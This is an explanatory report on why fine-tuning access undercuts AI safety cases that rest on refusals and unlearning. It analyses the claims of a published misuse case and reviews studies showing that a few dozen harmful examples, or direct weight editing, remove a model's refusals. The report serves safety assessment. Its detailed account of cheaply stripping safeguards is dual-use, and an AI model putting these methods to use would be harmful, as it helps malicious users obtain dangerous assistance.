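# Fine-tuning access as a defeater to safety claims based on refusals and unlearning

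## Safety cases, refusals, unlearning and fine-tuning explained

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model, usually on far less data than its original training used. Businesses do it to fit a general model to their own documents or house style. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, tend to argue that a model is safe to release either because it refuses dangerous requests or because it lacks the knowledge that would make its answers dangerous. Sometimes the developer has trained that knowledge out. Both arguments rely on tests of the developer's version of the model. A user who can fine-tune the model can change it after those tests, and the change may remove the property they measured.

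How much this weakens a defence depends on how the defence is structured, and safety engineers have a standard way to describe that structure.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, hospitals and the regulators of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Developers of the most capable AI models became interested in them in about 2024.

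A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use it to work out how a developer might show that a model is of no real use to computer hackers. Cut down to three lines, one strand of their template runs roughly like this:

- Claim: the model cannot raise a technical novice to the level of an apprentice hacker at finding security holes.
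- Argument: practice exercises with planted holes call on the same skills, so a model that does badly on them would be little help against real systems.
- Evidence: the model scored below the apprentice baseline on the exercises.

The claim concerns uplift, the added chance or scale of harm that a model gives a malicious user over what they could do without it. Nobody can check such a claim directly. The evidence is easy to check but narrow, so an argument has to connect it to the claim. That argument holds only if the exercises and circumstances of the test resemble real misuse, and a good safety case says so openly.

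A full case contains many such steps, and doubt accumulates across them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a case with only seven components. Assuming the components were independent and all necessary, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim. One doubtful step is therefore enough to undermine an otherwise strong case.

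### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is phrased as an exception: unless there is wind shear or turbulence higher up.

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by the part of the case they attack, as Goodenough (2015) had earlier done for software in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. In the hacking example, a novice using the model finds a hole in a working power company's network. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the scoring program had a fault and marked solved exercises as failures. An undercutting defeater breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim without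 disputing either. For instance, the score may be accurate and yet show little about the model's abilities because the evaluators never got it to perform at its best. Goodenough's example is the inference from passed tests to a working system, which fails if the tests missed important conditions.

Goemans and colleagues already include fine-tuning among the defeaters for their template. A hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, which would be better training material than the evaluators could get, and bring it to a level that the evaluators never saw. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. The panel gave the fine-tuning defeater the highest probability, 73%. The panel had forecast reasonably well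 on 100 questions from a public forecasting site, but its estimate deserves little weight because its members were copies of one model, and the reported margin of four points measures how closely repeated runs agreed, not how accurate they were.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives exact rules for how a defeater affects a safety case under Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such cases. A defeater may point at any part of the case, including another defeater. Each claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. If investigators refute the defeater, the case recovers. If they sustain it, the developer must either repair the case, and possibly the system too, or openly accept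 the flaw as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the risk is suitably insignificant.

A critic can use fine-tuning to defeat a safety case without demonstrating any harm, by raising an unanswered doubt about one necessary step. This leaves the safety claim unsupported, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

Developers can also search for defeaters in advance, and Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for claims that a model is too weak to help hackers. It has 19 questions under four headings: fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness, and the biases of the people writing the case. The checklist mentions misuse of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter) once, in an example of unpredictable uses. It also mentions fine-tuning once, as a technique that evaluators may rely on too heavily to draw out hidden abilities.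 A developer could answer all 19 questions carefully without asking whether users will run the same model that the evaluators tested.

### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

An inability argument is that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A safeguard argument is that the model is safe, despite having the capability, because measures stop people from using it. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential paper on AI safety cases, uses the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (the inability argument), because the robber is in jail, or because this particular robber does not steal.

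Safeguard arguments can rely on protections outside the model or inside it. Filters that screen a chat service's inputs and outputs run outside the model, on the provider's computers. A trained habit of refusing is part of the model itself, which is what fine-tuning changes.

Read strictly, an inability argument already accounts for fine-tuning. In *Safety Cases*, evaluators start from what users could do with an unrestricted model, for example after an open release. The model must fail the test tasks even after evaluators have fine-tuned it to succeed, and it must stay incapable through any modifications it undergoes while in use. A model that fails the tasks as released but succeeds after fine-tuning does not meet this standard.

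The safety argument a developer can use depends on what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were relying largely on inability arguments, stated or implied. Those arguments no longer work once a model is capable enough to help with misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from that situation. The developer must then either base its argument on safeguards or try to make the model incapable again.

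### What refusal training and unlearning change

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The original training sets the weights by having the model predict a huge amount of text. What the model learns about chemistry or network security is spread across the weights in ways that nobody can read off directly.

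Refusal training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it is likely to refuse requests of that kind. This changes how the model responds but does not target the knowledge an answer would draw on, so a model that reliably declines may still have everything it needs to answer. The usual evidence is a low rate of compliance over a large set of harmful requests, which developers offer in support of a safeguard argument.

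Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or capabilities from a finished model. Developers typically train the model to do badly on text about the hazardous subject, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. They then point to a low score on a test of the subject, ideally no better than guessing, which would be 25% on four-option questions. If the knowledge really is gone, the developer can again make an inability argument, even though the model used to be capable.

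The trouble lies in that "if". A model that has lost the knowledge would score 25%. So would a model in which the training had only blocked the usual routes to the knowledge and left it in place. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing evidence with a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Here E is the evidence and C the claim, and the fraction compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Let C be "the knowledge is gone" and E the low score after unlearning. If the score is about as likely either way, the fraction is close to one and its logarithm is close to zero, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing from the examination about whether the knowledge is gone. They need a test on which a model that lacks the knowledge would behave differently from one that still has it, and fine-tuning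 is the obvious candidate.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning uses the same machinery as the original training. The trainer supplies examples, each a prompt x with a desired answer y, and measures the model's error on an example as

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and p is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. The error is small when the model already finds the answer likely. A training step works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the error falls, moves the weights slightly that way, and repeats with further examples:

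θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L determines the direction of each step and η sets its size. Nothing in the formula protects earlier behaviour, so fine-tuning will make a change that lowers the error on the new examples even if it also weakens the model's tendency to refuse, unless the trainer has added something to prevent this.

In full fine-tuning every weight may move, which takes a good deal of computer memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the popular economy. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the large tables, or matrices, in which the model stores them. For a matrix W the corrected version is

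W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Take a toy matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million numbers. If B has ten columns and A has ten rows, the two together hold 20,000, so the trainer adjusts 2% as many numbers as before. The correction also makes a small file, which its maker can keep apart from the model and pass to anyone who has the same original. Training few numbers limits the form that the change can take. It does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

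Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of right answers supplied by the trainer. The model writes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to produce, but it can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. Failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on examples. *Safety Cases* calls training on examples the gold standard for inability arguments, because a model that still fails after training on correct demonstrations very probably cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated.

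### What different users can do

How the developer offers the model determines whether anyone outside the company can do any of this. With a fine-tuning API (the middle row below), the provider trains a version of the model for a customer, using the customer's data, and keeps the weights.

| Access | What the user can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Write prompts, including ones worded to get round refusals | Filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
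| Fine-tuning API | Also submit training examples (on some services, a scoring program for rewards) and use the resulting model | Also screen the training data and test the customer's version before serving it |
| Open weights | Run the model privately, train it on anything by any method, edit it directly, leave out the filters, hand on copies | Enforce a licence, where it can find the user |

Chat users all use the weights that the evaluators tested, or weights the provider has updated. The evaluators may have tried less hard than the public will, but they tested the right model. With a fine-tuning API, each customer creates a new model, though the provider can still inspect it. After an open release, nobody knows how many altered versions exist, and a developer who finds a mistake cannot withdraw the model because people can copy and redistribute it, as Goemans and colleagues point out.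 They conclude that a safety case for an open release needs more foresight than one for a hosted service.

Older industries have faced the same general problem. Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in older industries maintain the case until they decommission the system. Gohar and colleagues want developers to identify the version of the system that each recorded defeater concerns. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who fits a new light and shows that the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. The defeater is that "working now is not enough", because the customer also wants light next month. The remedy is to extend the claim to cover future use and find evidence for it, such as proof that the bulb is a long-lasting LED.

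Users with fine-tuning access can change a language model after its release. This access is first an undercutting defeater, because even if the refusal tests are sound and the released model behaves exactly as they indicate, the fine-tuned model may behave differently. Once somebody has fine-tuned the model and obtained dangerous help from it, the same access also supplies a rebutting defeater. Any safety claim based on refusals or unlearning therefore depends on whether evidence about the released model still holds for the model people end up using.

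## Which steps of a misuse safety case assume unchanged weights

Clymer and colleagues wrote a complete safeguard argument for an imaginary developer, with numbered claims and evidence for each, so a reader can identify exactly which steps fail when users can fine-tune the model. The developer offers an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and only attempts to cause such harm that last more than two weeks count.

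The example covers assistants that people use through the developer's servers. It sets aside the argument that open-weight models make society resilient enough to offset their dangers, and the paper never mentions fine-tuning by customers, even in its appendices. Its case would fail for a model that users can retrain, but given this scope, that is not a flaw in the paper. Still, other developers may well reuse the structure. Three of the paper's authors work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the case as a framework that developers will need to adapt to their own circumstances.

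### The claims

In plain words, the main claims and their support are as follows.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known path to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that path keeps risk below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
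| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Written procedures |
| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give a cautious upper bound on risk over the coming month | Red-team results and an uplift model |
| C2.2.1.3 | The safeguards in the tests are a cautious stand-in for those in use | A comparison of the two set-ups |
| C2.3 | The bound is below the threshold, and correction within a month keeps risk there | The definition of the threshold |
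| C3 | The safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment | Written procedures, and a judgement about outsiders |

The harmful requests that experts drew up for the tests are as representative after fine-tuning as before, because they reflect what a novice would want to know. C1 is a little less secure, because someone who trained the assistant on specialist material might give it an ability that the experts never assessed. A novice is unlikely to have the material or skill to do this, but a more expert person could do it and pass on the result.

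### Tested safeguards and deployed safeguards

The developer's main evidence comes from a red team, people it pays to try to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers to the experts' requests. The developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards), and plots the number of requests each person got answered against the time they spent. Real bans would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on a separate test of how hard the identity checks are to get past.

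C2.2.1.3 applies these results to the public product. According to Clymer and colleagues, the tested and deployed safeguards differ only in how often the developer patches them. In deployment, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). During the tests, it also retrains them whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers. The weights therefore change every day, but the safety case implicitly assumes that only the developer changes them.

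Fine-tuning access adds a second difference, much larger than the timing of patches. A user could train away only one of the example's six safeguards, refusal training. The others (identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, account bans, a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and the daily patches) depend on the developer running the service. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling such external safeguards trivial. With a fine-tuning API, the provider still runs the service, but a patch to the main model does not reach a customer's fine-tuned version unless the provider updates that version too.

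Fine-tuning access is an undercutting defeater for C2.2.1.3, since the red team timed only people who get past refusals by prompting. Clymer and colleagues try to make each approximation exaggerate the risk, for example by letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests, but a test without fine-tuning understates the risk of a product that offers it.

A partial remedy follows from the example safety case's own rule that red-teamers should have at least as much access to the safeguards and the underlying model as novice misusers will have. In the example, this means red-teamers can type anything into the assistant. The same rule would give them the fine-tuning API if the model has one, and the weights before an open release. The *Singapore Consensus* takes the same position on open-weight models, holding that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which evaluators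 imitate a hostile user to measure the most dangerous version of a model.

A neighbouring claim, C2.2.1.5, that the model behaves in the tests as it will in deployment, has a similar weakness. In support of it, Clymer and colleagues list three things that could make the model's behaviour dramatically different: harmful tendencies too rare for tests to catch, poisoned training data, and a model that fakes good behaviour. They dismiss poisoning on the grounds that nobody in a position to poison the data would plausibly want to help novices. But a fine-tuning customer supplies training data, and may be the very person who wants the help. Fine-tuning access is therefore an undermining defeater, because it discredits evidence that was reasonable for the original setting.

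### From a cost per request to a fixed cost

Knowing how many days it takes to get round the safeguards does not tell the developer how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues make the conversion with an uplift model, which estimates the yearly damage that the assistant adds. For any situation A, the risk is

R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) f_T(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D the expected damage from a successful one, and p_A(t) the chance of success for someone who puts in t days. The density f_T(t) describes how long people are willing to work on an attempt. The uplift of the safeguarded assistant is then

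U = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

where A_post is the situation with the assistant and its safeguards, and A_none the situation with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for R(A_none) contains p_pre, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This looks like a misprint for p_none, the curve for people with no assistant.)

Safeguards enter the model through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

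A user who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r requests answered by an assistant without safeguards. With safeguards, the same user must also spend a total of E(r) days evading them before having the same chance of success. The safeguards delay answers but don't permanently prevent them, so all of their benefit in this model comes from people giving up first.

A worked example shows how much depends on the shape of E(r). Suppose that a project needs 100 answered requests and that a novice can use five a day, so that it would take 20 days without safeguards. Suppose also that everyone persists for 14 days, the paper's minimum for an attempt, and then for a further period that varies from person to person, exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. For t above 14, the share of people willing to work for more than t days is

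P(T > t) = e^(−(t − 14)/30)

These are assumed figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| How the user gets past the safeguards | Evasion time, E(100) | Length of project | Share who persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, at one day of evasion per request | 100 days | 120 days | about 3% |
| Removing the refusals once, by fine-tuning | 2 days | 22 days | about 77% |
| Using a copy that somebody else has altered | 0 days | 20 days | about 82% |

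If only those who finish can succeed, and all of them are equally likely to, the risk is proportional to the last column. One round of fine-tuning raises the risk about 26-fold, and with a ready-made copy, the safeguards have no effect. Two days is probably more than the removal needs, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that AISI has put it at a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes.

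Fine-tuning replaces a delay on every request with a single delay at the start, and the difference grows with the size of the project. If a project needs 200 requests, a user who relies on prompting faces 240 days of work, and about one person in 1,900 persists. A user who has removed the refusals needs 42 days, and about 39% persist, compared with 42% if there had never been any safeguards. Under these assumptions, a one-off delay of F days multiplies the share of people who persist by e^(−F/30), however many requests follow. For the 100-request project, removing the refusals would have to take 100 days to deter as many people as a delay of one day per request does.

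The result is sensitive to how patient people are. With a mean patience of 300 days instead of 30, about 70% persist through the prompting route and 97% through one-off removal. Fine-tuning then matters much less, but only because the safeguards deter few people even without it. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

People can share jailbreaks too, but the developer in the paper's example keeps retraining the assistant to resist them. It pays for reported jailbreaks, and even buys them on black markets when the price falls to a level that a novice might pay. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within a day, after a handful of answers, and the next user has to find another. Evading the safeguards takes repeated effort because the developer keeps updating them. These updates don't reach an altered copy on a private computer, so once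 one person has done the work of altering the model, everyone else can just download it.

A red team confined to prompting supplies the wrong E(r). This is an undermining defeater for C2.2.3, the claim that the uplift model gives a cautious estimate of current risk. It doesn't make the equation itself wrong, since E(r) can have any shape, including a flat one.

### Correction within a month

C2.1 covers the case where the tests were wrong. The developer's red team keeps working after launch, and if the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

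To judge whether responding within a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly gets any request answered as if there were no safeguards. Risk climbs as people partway through their attempts speed up, then levels off. With their illustrative settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has two months to spare. They accept that a month would be too slow for any harm a user could cause within days.

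For this purpose, a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses is a universal jailbreak, and publishing a safer version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people already have. The three months in the simulation are then no longer a safety margin, because no correction reaches those copies in that time. The simulation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after the jailbreak appears, which is reasonable for about a month but doubtful for a file that may circulate for years.

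People copy and redistribute models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs, found 3,471 original models of this kind published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. One account responsible for 936 of these repackaged versions has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies still circulate.

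Released weights therefore provide a rebutting defeater to C2.1. Even if the developer follows every procedure and cuts off access to its own servers, the claim that it can correct the deployment will still be false.

A provider of a fine-tuning API can switch off a customer's version, which a developer that has released its weights cannot do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* overlooks this difference when it argues that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability in place, because fine-tuning endangers any model that users can fine-tune, including most commercial ones. The argument works for C2.2.1.3, since tests by prompting are a poor guide to either kind of product, but it does not work for C2.1. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also cites a demonstration on a closed model, but adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the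 weights are public.

### Whether outsiders will remove the safeguards

Support for C3 comes partly from the developer's commitment to keep the safeguards running and partly from a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That judgement is reasonable for an assistant on the company's own servers, since an outsider would have to break in. But fine-tuning customers can weaken the refusals without breaking in, by submitting training data, and the original judgement did not consider people with that access. C3 therefore faces an undermining defeater for a fine-tuning API until the developer has assessed its customers and its own controls over what they train.

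For open-weight models the defeater is a rebutting one, because many outsiders have already removed safeguards. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 separate producers of altered models, 61% of whom had published just one. Some had fine-tuned the model and others had edited it directly. A real weakness of the survey is that a language model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a different method, found 11,598 models without working safeguards among more than 700,000 on the same site. That is close to 10a Labs' total of 12,360 entries of all kinds, although the two searches covered different periods. The models in the 2025 paper averaged 15,461 downloads each, but one accounted for about 20 million, so the average is a poor guide to the typical model. Even if both counts are far too high, the judgement behind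 C3 does not hold for open weights.

Sharing also weakens that judgement. The judgement concerns an outsider with both the motive and the ability, but these can belong to different people. A hobbyist may strip the refusals from a model out of curiosity or irritation and publish the result, and a fraudster with no technical skill may then download it. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models. Its classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

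These figures are evidence about what happens to safeguards after a release, but they do not measure how much harm followed. Many of the altered models are small (41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops), whereas the safety case concerns an assistant able to help with large-scale harm. Still, assuming that people will leave a more capable model's safeguards alone would be risky.

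C3 gets only a few lines in the paper, but the whole case depends on it. C2 is the conditional claim that risk is acceptable if the safeguards stay in place. Without C3, the developer would have no grounds for saying that the deployed assistant is safe, even if every test result supporting C2 were sound.

Barrett and colleagues recommend writing such conditions into a safety case as explicit side-claims, so that reviewers can see and challenge them. Here the side-claim would be that only the developer changes the weights. For a chat-only assistant, this claim is easy to add and true unless the weights are stolen. A provider that sells fine-tuning would have to replace it with a claim about the versions its customers train, backed by tests of those versions. A developer that publishes the weights has no true claim to replace it with, and needs an argument that still holds after the safeguards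 have been removed.

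## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and why so little is needed

Researchers have known since October 2023 that a user with fine-tuning access can remove a model's refusals for less than a dollar. The models in those first experiments are now obsolete, but tests on newer ones have had similar results. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why so little fine-tuning is enough, and these matter for a safety case because they bear on whether better refusal training could solve the problem.

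### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They could access GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate is the share of replies rated 5, so replies that only partly comply don't count.

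They sorted the training data into three levels of risk. The first consisted of openly harmful requests with answers. The second consisted of ten harmless-looking examples that the team wrote to make the model put obedience first. These contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The third consisted of harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that people often use to make models more helpful.

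| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that look harmless (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates vary because each data set came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.)

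The run with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and on Llama 2 it took five training steps. Ten short examples can't have taught a model how to answer hundreds of other requests, so the model must already have had most of what went into the answers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, also concludes that fine-tuning removes guardrails and exposes the behaviour underneath, and doesn't seem to add anything new. A rating of 5 means that the reply did what the policy forbids, but the ratings don't measure whether the instructions in it would work.

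Three other teams got similar results on other models within about a month. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, worked on eight open-weight models from five organisations. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, took on the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had put through extensive safety training. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, through the API. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training.)

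| Study | Model | Data and cost | Before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 examples, one hour on one graphics processor | Harmful requests answered: 0–25.5% → 98–99.5% | Average of six tests, Llama 2 13B: 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Synthetic examples, number undisclosed, under $200 | Harmful requests refused: 95% → 0.6% | MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects: 62% → 63% |
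| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples, under $245 | Harmful requests answered: 6.8% → 94.9% | MMLU: 82.0% → 81.3% |

The effect spreads well beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues took their test questions from three categories they had left out of the training data (illegal activity, hate speech and malware). They trained only in English, but the share of harmful questions that a Llama 2 model answered rose from about 19% to 98.5% in Chinese and from about 19% to 92.5% in French. Fine-tuning on 50 examples was nearly as effective as fine-tuning on 100, with 93% of questions answered compared with 99.5%. Meta's safety training for the model had used around 100,000 examples.

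In the GPT-4 experiment, most of the $245 would be spent on collecting questions and answers. Training accounts for about $63, which is an estimate because OpenAI had not yet published a price. The 94.9% comes from only 59 test requests, taken from the same sources as the training data. When Zhan and colleagues tried 16 harder requests, the fine-tuned model answered ten immediately and refused six. It answered those six after a few turns of conversation, an approach that had no effect on the original GPT-4. OpenAI, which collaborated on the tests, added filters afterwards.

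Lermen and colleagues found that, with a simple prompting trick, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35–55% of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions refused none.

### Tests on newer models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers have learned since 2023 to make refusals withstand tampering. It covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five with extra protection against tampering. The researchers altered each model using nine methods, and tried 40 configurations of each method. For each model and method, they kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and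 convincing they are.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective method, and the unprotected models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Those unprotected models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious methods, so picking a method at random would work almost as well as searching for the best one. There is no sign in these scores that ordinary refusal training has become harder to remove, though they are not percentages of requests answered and can't be compared directly with the figures from 2023.

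Being larger doesn't seem to protect a model either. After training on 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86 against 0.81. The larger models may score higher only because they write better answers. Hossain and colleagues ran only a few tests at this scale and call them preliminary.

OpenAI found the same weakness in gpt-oss, its own open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals before its release, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI had given gpt-oss its latest safety training, so old or careless methods can't explain the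 result. But the team used OpenAI's own training systems, so the result is poor evidence of the resources an outsider would need.

Outsiders can also remove refusals from open-weight models without any training. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free program and no specialist hardware. The program's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in reporting large numbers.

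WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from NPR, also describes an increase in such models on Hugging Face, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. Its count covers only models whose makers edited the weights directly, so it doesn't conflict with the larger total that 10a Labs found for all methods. According to a research consortium that NPR cites, the edited models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

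Weight editing affects which remedies are worth considering, because even a model that resisted fine-tuning perfectly could lose its refusals if someone edited its weights directly.

### Why a hundred examples can undo a hundred thousand

Removing refusals takes less training than teaching them, partly because the task is simpler. Refusal training has to teach the model to turn down a request for malware but still help a student who asks how viruses spread, and it takes many varied examples to put that boundary in roughly the right place. When fine-tuning removes refusals, every example trains the model to answer, so the model can fit them all by no longer making the distinction.

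This explains why refusals should be easier to remove than to train, but not why a few fine-tuning steps are enough. Researchers have looked for the reason in what refusal training changes in a model.

### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time.) The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

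To test how much those openings matter, the team took the base version of the model, which had received no safety training, and supplied the first few words of its replies. Without a supplied opening, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply began with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The phrases work without safety training because, in ordinary text, a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all its effect by making a few opening words likely.

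The next step was to check whether real safety training takes this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of each model, position by position, as both processed the same harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [ P(w) / Q(w) ]

where P and Q are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token w. The divergence is zero when the versions agree. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. When the team supplied more and more of the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost never completing it to doing so more than half the time.

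The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens reliably with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Fine-tuning does most of its work in the same place. The training error on an example is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

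−log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, because it usually refuses, and each later word a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the first word adds 6.9 to the error and each later word adds about 0.7, so the first word adds about as much as the next ten combined. Training has the strongest effect where the error is largest, which here is the word that determines whether the model refuses or answers.

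Qi and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The error, the gradient and the resulting change in the model's predictions were all greatest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The team also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the model's predictions for the opening tokens can change. It reduced the damage, which is better evidence for the explanation than the timing alone. This method protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it.

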